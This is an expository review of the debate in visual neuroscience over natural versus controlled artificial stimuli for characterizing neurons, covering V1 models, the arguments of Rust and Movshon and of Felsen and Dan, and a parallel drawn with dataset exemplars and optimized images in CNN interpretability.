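# Natural and artificial stimuli in sensory neuroscience, and dataset examples and optimized images in interpretability

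## How neurons and network units are probed with stimuli

Sensory neuroscience studies how nerve cells turn light, sound and touch into electrical signals. Much of what neuroscientists know about single cells comes from presenting stimuli to an animal, recording the brief electrical pulses (spikes) that a cell fires, and looking for a rule that links the stimuli to the spikes. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how artificial neural networks work internally, apply a similar procedure to the units of a network that classifies photographs. In both fields, the resulting rule depends on the stimuli used. Vision scientists have long disagreed about whether to use photographs and films of the world or simpler patterns built in the laboratory. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, ranks this among the most persistent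 and heated disputes in experimental design.

The stimuli that physiologists favour have changed several times. In 1958 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats, using the small spots of light that had worked well on cells of the retina. The cortical cells hardly responded. As Hubel recalled in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), a cell then fired furiously when they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was responding to an unplanned stimulus, the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, rather than to the dot, and it responded only when that line fell within a narrow range of orientations. Bars and edges then became standard, followed by gratings (stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave) and later random noise. By 2005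 physiologists were also testing their models on films taken from the head of a cat roaming through a forest and on stretches of Disney's *Tarzan*.

### Describing a neuron

Characterizing a neuron means finding a description that predicts its response to stimuli that were not used to create the description. Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) set a high standard in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*: we know what the visual system does once we can predict its response to any stimulus, including natural ones.

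A tuning curve plots a cell's average response against one property of the stimulus, such as the direction in which a grating drifts. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* describes a typical stimulus set for mice, in which gratings drift in eight directions at five temporal frequencies. Each combination is shown for two seconds and repeated 15 times in random order. With a one-second pause after each presentation, the full set takes half an hour. Averaging over the repeats for each direction gives eight points on a curve, and the direction at the peak is the cell's preferred direction. However, the curve covers only gratings, so it doesn't show how the cell would respond to a natural scene.

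A description that applies to any image starts from the receptive field, the region and pattern of input that changes a neuron's response. Modellers usually write it as a linear filter, which is a list of weights, one for each point of the image (and, in fuller versions, for each moment of the recent past). The linear-nonlinear model multiplies each point's brightness by its weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve to give a firing rate:

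*r* = *f*(**k** · **s**)

Here **s** is the stimulus, **k** is the filter, **k** · **s** is the sum of the stimulus values weighted by the filter, *f* is the curve and *r* is the firing rate. The curve keeps the rate between zero and the cell's maximum.

An imaginary cell covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, with brightness measured from the background grey, so grey counts as 0. Each row of its filter has the weights −1, +2, −1, and *f* gives 10 spikes per second for every unit of the weighted sum above zero and nothing below. A vertical line of brightness 1 down the middle column gives a sum of 3 × 2 = 6, hence 60 spikes per second. If the line moves one column to the left, the sum is −3 and the cell is silent. A horizontal line in any row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and uniform light over the whole patch also gives 0.

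The toy cell behaves much like what Hubel and Wiesel called a simple cell. The receptive field of a simple cell has separate regions where light raises or lowers the firing rate, with straight parallel borders between them. Hubel reports that, like the toy cell, a simple cell does not respond to diffuse light or to a line at right angles to the best one, and that its response drops sharply when the best line moves sideways. Hubel and Wiesel's definition also required that the cell's responses to other shapes be predictable from a map of those regions. They called cells that failed this definition complex. A complex cell responds about equally well to a line of the right orientation anywhere in its receptive field, which no single filter can reproduce.

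The energy model, the usual account of complex cells, uses two filters of the same orientation whose stripes lie a quarter of a cycle apart. It squares the output of each filter and adds the squares. For example, the filters could be (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) over four columns. A bright line in any one column produces an output of +1 or −1 from one filter and 0 from the other, so the sum of squares is always 1. A dark line also gives 1, and uniform light gives 0.

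Carandini and colleagues show how well the simple version of the model works on a cell from a guinea pig's retina. The experimenters fitted the model to 100 seconds of randomly flickering light, estimating the filter by the spike-triggered average (the mean of the stimuli that preceded the cell's spikes). They then played a new stretch of flicker. At one moment the filter's output was about 63, in arbitrary units, and the curve converted this to 117 spikes per second. Over the whole test the model accounted for 81 per cent of the variance in the firing rate. This is a good fit, but the new flicker had the same average brightness and contrast as the old, and Carandini and colleagues expect the predictions to worsen quickly if almost any aspect of the test changes.

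### Why the stimuli must be chosen

A cell can't be shown every possible image, so its responses have to be modelled. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, calculates the number of possible images for a patch of 8 × 8 pixels (V1 is the primary visual cortex, where Hubel and Wiesel worked). With 6 bits of grey level, each of the 64 pixels can take 64 values, so the patch can take 2^(6 × 64) = 2^384 forms, which is more than 10^100. Li (2025), in *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus*, reaches 10^100 with 10 × 10 pixels and only ten grey levels, and notes that this is 10^20 times the estimated number of atoms in the universe. For still images on an ordinary colour monitor of 600 × 800 pixels, the count has more than three million digits. Hubel and Wiesel kept the cell that responded to the edge of the glass on their electrode for nine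 hours, which they regarded as especially stable. That is enough time to show about 65,000 images at two per second.

An experimenter therefore has to test a small sample of images and make an assumption about the rest. The strongest of the usual assumptions is linearity, meaning that the response to two patterns shown together is the sum of the responses to each. If it held exactly, 64 measurements, one for each pixel of the 8 × 8 patch, would be enough to predict every other response by addition. As Victor explains, any other set of 64 independent patterns would work equally well, including sine-wave gratings, and a fixed curve at the output would require only a few more measurements. This method fails for a nonlinear neuron, whose response to a combination can differ greatly from the sum of its responses to the parts. Nonlinearity and narrow tuning cause more trouble in neurons farther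 from the eye. The description of these neurons then depends on the stimulus ensemble, which is the whole set of stimuli in the experiment together with the frequency and correlations of their features.

### Four kinds of stimulus

A parametric stimulus, such as a bar, spot or grating, is an artificial pattern defined by a few quantities that the experimenter sets. In *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons*, mice saw 36 gratings, one for each combination of twelve directions and three diameters.

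Noise stimuli are patterns chosen at random. The same mice watched black and white squares appear at random on a grey grid, at five frames a second, with 1.5 per cent of the squares showing at any time. White noise is denser. The brightness of a spot, or of every pixel, takes a new random value every 10 to 20 milliseconds, independent of the last. Chichilnisky set out the standard way of fitting a linear-nonlinear model to white-noise data in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (2001).

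A natural stimulus is a photograph, film or recording of the world whose individual features the experimenter does not control. In *A transcriptomic axis predicts state modulation of cortical interneurons*, mice also saw 1,000 photographs per session, for half a second each. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large image collection built for computer vision research, and the experimenters adjusted their contrast but did not otherwise control their contents.

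Finally, a computer can synthesize an optimized image, one that activates a single neuron as strongly as possible. According to Victor, the optimized images for neurons deep in the visual system have features that look naturalistic to people but that nobody can name, and they drive those neurons better than real photographs do.

### What natural images have in common

Photographs occupy a very small corner of the space of possible images, and three statistical regularities describe part of what sets them apart.

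Neighbouring points in a natural image tend to have similar brightness, and Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001) show in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* that this correlation weakens with distance. They also describe an experiment by Kersten (1987), who asked people to guess missing pixels in a picture with 16 grey levels. From the share of correct guesses, he estimated that a pixel carried about 1.4 bits of information, compared with 4 bits if all 16 levels were equally likely and the pixels were independent. Even at 1.4 bits per pixel, an 8 × 8 patch has about 2^90 forms, or 10^27, which is too many to search exhaustively.

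The power spectrum of an image gives the strength of each spatial frequency, *f*, which is the number of light-dark cycles within a given width. Broad shading has a low frequency and fine texture a high one. In natural images, power falls roughly as 1/*f*², so doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. *Multiscale relevance of natural images* reports an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 for patches of a photograph of savanna in Botswana, excluding the highest frequencies, where the camera distorts the result. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlation function, so it describes the same structure as the correlation between points.

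Victor gives a reason for the exponent. Someone who walks forward into a landscape sees another landscape: distant objects grow, near ones pass out of view, and the statistics as a whole should stay the same. So no scale can be special. In a two-dimensional image the number of components at frequency *f* grows in proportion to *f*, and the total power between *f* and 2*f* is then the integral of (1/*f*²) × 2π*f*, which equals 2π ln 2 whatever the value of *f*. Every doubling of scale has an equal share. (A grating has all its power at a single frequency, and white noise has equal power at all of them.)

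The third regularity is structure that correlations do not capture. Means and correlations would specify natural images completely if the images followed a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, which they do not. Simoncelli and Olshausen show an image of Gaussian noise whose spectrum has been adjusted to fall like a photograph's, and it has no edges or contours. This image is a simple naturalistic stimulus, meaning a constructed stimulus that shares chosen statistical properties with natural images. Conversely, a photograph still shows its lines and edges after its spectrum is flattened.

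A filter of the simple-cell type, applied across a photograph, produces outputs with a sharp peak at zero and much longer tails than a Gaussian with the same variance, so most outputs are near zero and a few are very large. In pictures taken in the woods, Ruderman and Bialek found that no local linear filtering removed this non-Gaussian shape, although a simple "gain control" nonlinearity largely did. Much of what a person would name in a picture depends on its non-Gaussian statistics. *Two-Dimensional Hermite Filters Simplify the Description of High-Order Statistics of Natural Images* attributes lines, corners and edges to these statistics, and describes them as hard to analyse because there are so many of them.

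### Units in artificial networks

A convolutional network is a program that processes an image in layers. Each layer applies a set of small filters at every position of its input, which is the image for the first layer and the previous layer's output for later ones. Each filter produces a map of numbers, one per position. The whole map is a channel, and the number at a single position is a neuron. A unit is whichever element a researcher wants to interpret, which can be a neuron, a channel, or a learned feature made from a combination of neurons. In a typical network, a first-layer neuron is a linear-nonlinear model that computes a weighted sum and passes it through a fixed curve. Units in later layers are built from many such steps in sequence.

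A researcher can compute a unit's activation for any image exactly, as often as desired, without an animal or an electrode. This removes the noise and the nine-hour limit, but there are still too many possible images to test them all, so researchers have to choose which ones to look at. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this, dataset search and activation maximization.

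Dataset search produces dataset exemplars, which are inputs chosen from an existing dataset because they activate the unit strongly. An exemplar may be a whole photograph or part of one. *DUNE* (2026), for instance, ranks single locations within the images and represents the unit by the *k* locations with the highest activation. Activation maximization produces an optimized image, which interpretability researchers also call a feature visualization. If *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for an image *x*, the top exemplar is the *x* with the largest *a*(*x*) in the dataset. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) defines the optimized image as the *x* with the largest *a*(*x*) among all possible inputs. By this definition, no photograph can activate the unit more strongly than the optimized image. However, the computer searches for that image by starting from noise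 and adjusting the pixels step by step, so it may stop at a lower peak.

Exemplars are ordinary photographs, usually laid out in a grid, and the viewer has to work out what they share. Optimized images are mostly fine-grained noise when made without constraints, but suitable constraints produce recognizable motifs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, describe stripes, colours and textures for a network's lower layers and objects or their parts for its higher layers.

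*Feature Visualization* (2017) compares dataset examples with optimized images for units of GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. One optimized image for unit 143 of layer mixed4a seems to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and downward curves. Further images, optimized to differ from one another, include some without eyes and one with upward curves, so fur texture is a better guess at what the unit detects. The dataset examples broadly fit this guess, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. Another unit in the same network can't be described in a single phrase, because it responds to cat faces, foxes and car bodies.

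Both choices here concern what a neuron or unit responds to, which is a separate question from how much it contributes to behaviour. A vision scientist with a few hours of recording time has to decide whether to use natural stimuli or controlled artificial ones. An interpretability researcher has to decide whether to describe a unit by the dataset examples that activate it most or by an image optimized to activate it.

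## The case for controlled artificial stimuli

Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, defend the use of laboratory-made stimuli. Like their opponents, they want a model that predicts a neuron's response to any image, including natural scenes. But they object to using photographs and films as the main tool for finding that model. They argue that physiologists should build it from responses to artificial stimuli and then test it with natural ones.

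Rust and Movshon argue that the study of V1 had gone well and that its history shows how the classical method succeeds. In this method, a physiologist treats the current model as a hypothesis, designs a stimulus that could expose a fault in it, and amends the model if the fault appears. Rust and Movshon were replying to two claims that were gaining ground in 2005, both of which they call fallacies: that forty years of experiments had missed important aspects of how V1 cells behave, and that this was because bars and gratings were too simple.

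### The old model of V1 and five additions

By about 1985 physiologists had the linear-nonlinear model for simple cells and the energy model for complex cells, which Rust and Movshon call the old standard models. Both treated spikes as a Poisson process, in which the chance of a spike depends on the current firing rate but not on when the last spike occurred. According to Rust and Movshon, the models predicted the selectivity of V1 cells for bars, edges and gratings, and accounted credibly for responses to checkerboards, random-dot textures and even photographs. Experiments also revealed failures, which led to five additions to the models.

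The spike-triggered average can't reveal the filters of a complex cell, because the cell responds to bright and dark lines alike and the two cancel in the mean. Physiologists therefore used spike-triggered covariance, which looks for patterns whose strength varies unusually much or little among the stimuli that preceded spikes. Carandini and colleagues report that this method found two filters in most complex cells of the cat, as the energy model requires. In some complex cells of the monkey, it found additional excitatory filters and also suppressive ones. Rust and Movshon add that models may have to replace the simple squaring of filter outputs with more general curves.

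A second addition is gain control, which changes a cell's sensitivity according to what else is in view. Rust and Movshon distinguish three kinds: one depends on the average light level, one on local contrast, and one on how the surrounding stimulation changes over time. The usual model of contrast gain control is divisive normalization, in which the pooled activity of nearby neurons divides each neuron's output. For an imaginary cell, let *c* be the contrast of a grating at the preferred orientation and *m* the contrast of a second grating at right angles to it, and let the firing rate be

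*r* = 100 × *c*² / (0.1² + *c*² + *m*²)

With the preferred grating alone, contrasts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give 50, 80 and 94 spikes per second, so the response levels off. The second grating alone gives no response, but adding it at a contrast of 0.4 to a preferred grating at 0.2 lowers the rate from 80 to 19. A single filter matched to the preferred grating gives zero for the second one, so it would predict 80 with or without the second grating. Physiologists discovered this suppression, called cross-orientation inhibition, by superimposing gratings.

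The third addition is contrast adaptation, in which a cell's response depends on the contrast of earlier stimuli, partly through its own past activity and partly through changes in its inputs. The fourth is an inhibitory signal from the surround, because stimuli outside the classical receptive field can suppress the response to a stimulus inside it. Some of this signal comes from other cortical areas. Finally, the Poisson assumption fails over intervals shorter than about 50 milliseconds. Rust and Movshon would replace it with a realistic account of how a cell generates spikes, such as the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the electrical currents in a nerve cell.

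The old models with these five additions make up the "new standard model". Rust and Movshon stress that physiologists discovered and characterized every addition with synthetic stimuli, such as bars and gratings, rather than natural ones. They add that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the new model fails to capture.

### Tracing a response to its cause

Some researchers use natural images without recording from any neuron. They work out which set of filters would process natural scenes best, then compare those filters with real cells. Rust and Movshon find the idea appealing but object that nobody knows what the brain optimizes. One group looks for a sparse code, in which few filters are active at once, while others look for filters whose outputs are statistically independent. The details of the resulting filters depend on the goal chosen, so the filters give only a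 qualitative impression of the real mechanisms. Most of them also resemble only the simple cells of the old model.

They mainly criticize experiments that show natural images to an animal and derive a model from the responses. Suppose a cell fires when a photograph of a branch falls on its receptive field. The photograph contains the edge of the branch, the texture of its bark, its shadow, and a contour that continues beyond the receptive field. These features tend to occur together in nature, so a physiologist can't tell from the response which of them drove the cell. With artificial stimuli, the physiologist can show each feature alone.

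Spike-triggered methods have the same difficulty. Rust and Movshon say that these methods give an unbiased result only if the stimuli are uncorrelated, have intensities drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and span every dimension of interest. Natural images fail at least the first two conditions. An analyst can correct for the correlations, but if the structure of the system is unknown, the analyst has to assume something about the computation that the experiment was meant to discover. Rust and Movshon find it ironic that only a comprehensive model of the neuron could show which statistics of natural scenes matter to it.

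### What a poor fit shows

When researchers fit models to responses to natural images, the predictions were often disappointing. Rust and Movshon cite David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), whose model captured only a small fraction of the variance in V1 responses to natural image sequences. Some took such results as a sign that our understanding of V1 has deep limits, but Rust and Movshon offer a simpler explanation, which is that fitting methods build in a model of their own. Most assume one or more linear filters, an instantaneous nonlinearity and Poisson spikes, which is a variant of the old standard model. Such a model has no gain control, adaptation or surround, so it should predict poorly.

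A model without gain control would tend to overestimate the response of the imaginary cell above to photographs with strong contours at right angles to the preferred orientation. The experimenter would see the error but could not tell from the photographs whether gain control, adaptation, the surround or some unknown mechanism had caused it. Three measurements would reveal the inhibition, one for each of two gratings shown alone and then one for both shown together.

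This explanation fits the 2004 experiment less well than Rust and Movshon suggest, because the model in that experiment did not leave out everything that gratings had revealed. Carandini and colleagues, who included Rust and Gallant, say it could approximate contrast gain control and influences from outside the receptive field. They attribute its modest performance mainly to its linear treatment of time, which could not capture how natural stimulation changes a cell's temporal response.

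Rust and Movshon also consider a model that combines all the known mechanisms but still fails on natural scenes. The failure would show that something was missing, but they think more natural scenes would not help identify it. Physiologists would have to return to artificial stimuli designed to test particular hypotheses. Rust and Movshon say it would be foolish not to draw on the structure of natural images when designing these stimuli.

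### Exploration and testing

The argument applies to areas that physiologists already know well. Rust and Movshon concede that natural stimuli may be the best or even the only way to begin studying neurons with complex properties and unknown circuitry, such as those in higher cortical areas. They divide discovery into an exploratory phase, in which physiologists choose stimuli mostly because they make the cells respond, and a later model-building phase, in which physiologists form hypotheses and run controlled tests. They place research on V1 firmly in the second phase.

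Movshon restated the position eleven years later in *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* (2016), a Vision Sciences Society symposium. He argued that the fact that vision evolved to work in the natural world doesn't mean researchers need natural images to study it. He listed useful synthetic stimuli, from lines and gratings to textures with controlled statistics, and suggested that these should be enough. The textures are closer to natural images than any of the classical stimuli are.

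Other speakers at the symposium offered both support and counterarguments. Jenny Read, who studies depth vision in the praying mantis, described stimuli that can't occur in nature. In an anti-correlated stereogram, points that are bright in one eye's image are dark in the other's. The insect's reaction could help show whether it finds depth by correlating the two images. Roland Fleming, who studies why silk looks soft and honey looks runny, said that only real or photorealistic stimuli produce those impressions. He works with computer simulations, which let him control the physics, and hopes they will lead to simpler stimuli with the same effect. This fits well with Rust and Movshon's two phases. Johannes Burge's results are harder to reconcile with the order of those phases. He used natural stimuli to derive the best rules for judging depth and speed, and found that the same rules predicted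 how people perform with classic artificial stimuli.

### A model fitted to photographs

Rust and Movshon argued mostly from the history of physiology. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo, 2019) added an example from human vision, in which a model did well on a large collection of natural images but got a basic effect wrong.

The collection was an image quality database. It contains photographs damaged by compression, noise and other distortions, together with people's ratings of the results. The model passes an image through four stages that stand for processing from the retina to V1. The last stage applies filters of several scales and orientations, followed by divisive normalization. In outline, each filter's response is

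*x* = *e* / (*b* + *H* · *e*)

where *e* is the strength of the filters' outputs, *b* is a constant that limits the division when the outputs are weak, and *H* is a table of weights that specifies how much each filter suppresses each other one. The predicted visibility of a distortion is the distance between the model's responses to the original and the damaged photograph. In the version called Model A, only filters of the same scale and orientation suppress one another. After training on one twenty-fifth of the database, Model A predicted the ratings better than the Structural Similarity index, the standard measure in the field.

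Martinez-Garcia and colleagues then tested the model on contrast masking, in which a background makes a pattern harder to see, especially when the two have similar spatial frequencies and orientations. They simulated the model's responses to a coarse vertical pattern and a fine horizontal one, on backgrounds of varying frequency, orientation and contrast. The responses correctly rose with the contrast of the pattern and levelled off, were larger for the coarse pattern than for the fine one, and fell with stronger backgrounds. But coarse backgrounds suppressed the response to the fine pattern as much as fine backgrounds did, whereas anyone looking at the stimuli can see that fine backgrounds mask it more.

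They argue that the database is the cause. Its photographs and distortions include no systematic examples of masking between frequencies, so a model could earn a high score without predicting this masking correctly. The model's first stage converts light into perceived brightness. This conversion is known to be strongly nonlinear, but the fit made it almost linear. They suspect the photographs covered too narrow a range of light levels to require the nonlinearity.

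Model B lets filters of different scales and orientations suppress one another, and it has an extra constant that keeps the overall size of the responses steady while the modeller changes other values. With Model A's settings, it produced the same error. Because each artificial pattern activates a known group of filters, the researchers could see which values to change to correct this. They lowered *b*, especially for fine scales, so that suppression had more effect at those scales. They also gave coarse filters less weight in the suppressing pool and fine filters more. Fine backgrounds then suppressed the fine pattern more than coarse ones did, and the model's agreement with the database ratings did not change significantly.

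Martinez-Garcia and colleagues tuned Model B by hand, compared its curves with visible trends rather than new measurements, and did not retrain it on the database. A flexible model trained on the same photographs might therefore have found the right masking by itself. Still, the two versions of Model B predicted different masking but matched the ratings about equally well, so the database provided almost no basis for choosing the correct one. This is good evidence for Rust and Movshon's claim that designed stimuli can locate a fault that a large natural set conceals. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues give milder practical advice than Rust and Movshon. They recommend alternating natural and artificial data during fitting, with the natural data setting the main trends.

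Uncontrolled photographs can also mislead when used as a benchmark, the role Rust and Movshon assign to them. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) tested a simple V1-like model, which should be poor at recognizing objects, on a standard set of natural images. It beat the best recognition systems of the time. A high score on that test was thus weak evidence that a system had solved object recognition, so Pinto and colleagues designed a "simpler" test to better cover the variation of real objects.

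### A model that nobody could fit

The weakest point in Rust and Movshon's case is their claim that natural scenes had never refuted the new standard model. They acknowledge that physiologists had discovered its parts mostly in isolation, and that no method could measure all of them in a single cell. Without a complete set of values for any real neuron, the model made no definite prediction that a film could contradict, so the lack of a refutation counts for little. Rust and Movshon themselves say that until someone could fit the full model, nobody could know whether poor predictions came from known mechanisms or new ones. That is a reason to suspend judgement about how well physiologists understood V1, but it doesn't justify calling the pessimists' view a fallacy.

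Their historical argument, that artificial stimuli revealed all five additions, is also weaker if physiologists had seldom used anything else. Designed stimuli are best at testing mechanisms that someone has already thought of. The first orientation-selective cell that Hubel and Wiesel found responded to the edge of a glass slide, which was an artificial stimulus but not one they had designed. Golan (2023) argues that large natural-image experiments may be inconclusive because nobody designed them to decide between mechanisms, while controlled experiments inherit the bias of the theories behind them.

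Later experiments tested parts of the new model on natural images. *Flexible Gating of Contextual Influences in Natural Vision* (Schwartz, 2015) reports how the surround affected 126 V1 neurons. The standard normalization model, in which the surround always contributes to the division, predicted the suppression poorly. Predictions improved when the model could switch the surround on or off for each image, using a rule derived from natural image statistics that depended on whether the image's centre and surround were statistically alike. This counts against Rust and Movshon's low opinion of reasoning from natural scenes to mechanisms, since that reasoning produced a quantitative prediction about real cells. The test did not refute their full model, though, because the version that failed contained only some of its parts.

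Natural images have also changed the account of gain control inside the receptive field. Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, fitted a model with divisive normalization to the responses of 166 neurons in two monkeys that viewed natural images and textures. Features with similar orientations contributed about 1.5 times as much to the suppressing pool as dissimilar ones, whereas the textbook account has all orientations contributing equally. Normalization raised the share of explainable variance captured from 46.6 to 49.6 per cent, but a version with equal weights reached 48.9, so the unequal weights account for a small part of the gain. Natural stimuli helped to build this model, contrary to Rust and Movshon's rule. But Burg and colleagues started from a mechanism that earlier physiologists had established with gratings, and they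 checked the fitted model with simulated gratings, which produced cross-orientation inhibition in half the cells.

A three-layer convolutional network reached 52.3 per cent on the same recordings, so normalization of this kind and the energy model leave some of the predictable response unexplained. A wider range of suppression is one possible explanation for the rest. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that the images that least activate a V1 neuron are particular combinations of orientation, spatial frequency, phase and size, not only orientations at right angles to the preferred one. These images were found by synthesizing images and by screening very large numbers of them.

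## The case for natural stimuli

In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) share Rust and Movshon's goal of understanding how neurons process what animals see in nature. They argue that this requires knowing both what natural stimuli are like and how neurons respond to them. Most ideas about sensory processing had come from simple parametric stimuli, and a growing number of researchers doubted that these alone were enough. Felsen and Dan call natural stimuli vital in their discussion of the early visual pathway, but doubts about using only simple stimuli still leave room for gratings.

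Bruno Olshausen and David Field were gloomier. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), they estimated that as much as 85 per cent of what V1 does remained unexplained. According to Olshausen, in *Publications*, the article grew out of the chapter *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*

The case for natural stimuli combines three arguments that need different evidence. The first is that sensory systems are adapted to natural input, so natural input should show how they work. The second is that a nonlinear neuron's responses to simple stimuli don't reveal how it will respond to a natural scene. The third is that a parametric stimulus set contains only the variations the experimenter thought to include.

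### Adaptation to natural input

The efficient coding hypothesis holds that sensory circuits, which evolve and develop in the natural environment, encode natural stimuli with little waste. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues summarize the support for it in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* (2005). The frequency tuning of the retina and of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between eye and cortex, suits the power spectrum of natural scenes and removes much of the correlation between neighbouring points. Theorists had also derived properties of simple and complex cells from the statistics of natural images.

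Rust and Movshon complained that most such derivations produced only the simple cells of the old model. There were exceptions. Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) chose the weights of divisive normalization to suit a general collection of natural images, and the resulting model described the nonlinear behaviour of typical V1 neurons well. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, obtained a wide variety of surround effects from a single model that represents each image with as few active units as possible.

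In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000), Vinje and Gallant looked for sparse coding in 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They showed films that imitated what a neuron receives when a monkey looks around a still photograph, with the view resting on one spot for about a third of a second before jumping to another. The smallest version of each film covered only the neuron's receptive field. Versions two, three or four times as wide also showed the natural surroundings.

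Their measure of sparseness compares a neuron's responses *r* across the *n* frames of a film:

*S* = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 1/*n*), where *A* = (mean of *r*)² / (mean of *r*²)

With four frames, responses of 10, 10, 10 and 10 give *S* = 0. Responses of 20, 20, 0 and 0 give 67 per cent, and 40, 0, 0 and 0 give 100 per cent, although the average response is the same in all three cases. Mean sparseness across the 61 neurons was 41 per cent for the smallest films and 52, 61 and 62 per cent for the wider ones. Wider films also made the neurons' responses less alike. Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses to a film as a vector and measured the angle between pairs of neurons. An angle of 0° means two neurons have the same pattern of responses, and 90° means they never respond to the same frame. The mean angle rose from 51° for the smallest films to 67° for the widest.

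Olshausen also draws on their 2002 follow-up, which measured how much information neurons transmitted. One neuron transmitted 13.1 bits per second when the film covered only its receptive field, and 28.4 when the film was four times as wide. Its information per spike rose from 0.18 to 0.67 bits. These figures imply that it fired about 73 spikes per second with the narrow film and 42 with the wide one, so it conveyed more information with fewer spikes. Across the sample, the widest films raised the mean information per spike by a factor of 1.85 but increased information per second only modestly. More recent evidence from mice also fits a sparse code. In *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, Yoshida and Ohki (2020) reconstructed natural images from the activity of a small number of highly responsive V1 neurons, and adding the remaining neurons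 made the reconstruction worse.

However, physiologists already knew from synthetic stimuli that the surround suppresses V1 cells. In 1992 Knierim and Van Essen placed a bar in the receptive field and a texture of other bars around it. The texture reduced the responses of 122 cells by 34 per cent on average. In 41 per cent of the cells the amount of suppression depended on the texture, and most of these fired more when the surrounding bars differed in orientation from the central one.

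Vinje and Gallant's own control experiment is a bigger problem for anyone who cites their result as proof that natural stimuli are necessary. They tested 22 neurons with rapid sequences of gratings, one and two times as wide as the receptive field, and found no significant difference in sparseness between gratings and natural films. They suggest that the oriented contours in both stimuli may produce the effect. A sample of 22 could miss a modest difference, and the control did not include the widest films. Still, it gives little reason to think that an experiment with gratings would have missed the sparsening. The natural films added an estimate of how strongly the surround acts in something close to ordinary vision, and a possible purpose for the surround's effect. Vinje and Gallant say only that natural images can complement conventional stimuli.

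Felsen and colleagues' experiment makes a stronger case, because it compares natural images with random patterns that should drive the energy model equally well. They recorded from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetized cats and began by estimating each cell's preferred features from its responses to photographs. For most complex cells these were a pair of striped filters like those in the energy model. For every photograph, a patch of 12 × 12 pixels, they then generated a random pattern with the same overall contrast and the same "feature contrast", *x*, which is the output of the preferred feature when it serves as a filter. To measure how sensitive a cell was to the feature, they fitted its responses with

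*r* = *r*₀ + *βx*²

in which a higher *β* means a larger response to the same amount of the feature. The energy model predicts the same *β* for photographs and for their random partners. In 14 complex cells, with 24 preferred features between them, *β* was markedly higher for the photographs. In 14 simple cells there was no significant difference.

The experimenters used two kinds of hybrid image to find the cause. In one, they kept a photograph's power spectrum but scrambled its phases, which determine how the light and dark cycles of different frequencies line up. This removed the edges. In the other, they kept the phases, which preserved the edges, but made the power random. Complex cells were more sensitive to their preferred features in the images with natural phases than in random patterns, but the images with natural power produced no significant increase. A complex cell therefore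 seems to respond more strongly to its preferred stripes when they belong to a real contour.

This result counts against the energy model, but not clearly against the new standard model that Rust and Movshon defend. Felsen and colleagues suggest that divisive normalization could explain it if the other contents of natural images suppress complex cells less than random patterns do. They also consider additional excitatory filters, which physiologists had already used synthetic stimuli to find in monkeys. They checked one familiar mechanism, cross-orientation inhibition, and found it unlikely to be responsible. They also used images that don't occur in nature to trace the effect to phase. Other physiologists had already used superimposed gratings to find that the responses of complex cells depend on relative phase in a way the energy model can't explain.

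Evidence for adaptation also comes from development. Pecka, Han and colleagues (2014), in *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes*, found that V1 neurons need normal visual experience after the eyes open to become sensitive to the structure of natural surroundings. This sensitivity makes the neurons respond more selectively to full natural scenes and raises their information rate.

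There is good evidence that the visual system is adapted to natural scenes, but that doesn't mean natural scenes are the best tool for finding out how it works. Carandini and colleagues point to Hodgkin and Huxley, who held the voltage across the membrane at fixed levels, a highly artificial condition, to work out how nerve cells generate spikes. Injecting natural-looking currents would probably not have led them to their equations, even with modern computers.

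### Extrapolating from simple stimuli

In his part of Carandini and colleagues' review, Olshausen points out that if a system is nonlinear, its responses to a reduced set of stimuli don't guarantee correct predictions for combinations of those stimuli. Suppose a patch of a scene can contain any of 20 features, each either present or absent. For a linear neuron, 20 measurements would be enough. A neuron that responds to particular pairs would require another 190, and one that responds to triples 1,140 more. Showing all of the roughly one million combinations at two per second would take six days. Olshausen sees the same rapid growth in combinations in experiments that use bars and gratings to study the surround. He prefers to test neurons in the contexts that natural scenes provide, assuming that these are most likely to reveal the nonlinearities that matter for vision.

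Photographs are a reduced set too, so by the same logic a model built from them is not guaranteed to predict responses to gratings, or even to different photographs. Whatever stimuli are used, extrapolation depends on whether the model includes the right nonlinearities, and simple stimuli are sometimes enough to find them. Medical Xpress' *Modeling how we see natural scenes* (2008) describes a model of the early visual pathway that Mante and colleagues built from responses to gratings of different brightness and contrast. The model also predicted responses to a different class of stimuli. *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* reports that an account of how V1 cells detect the direction of motion, developed using random bars, also held for cells in cats that watched short natural films.

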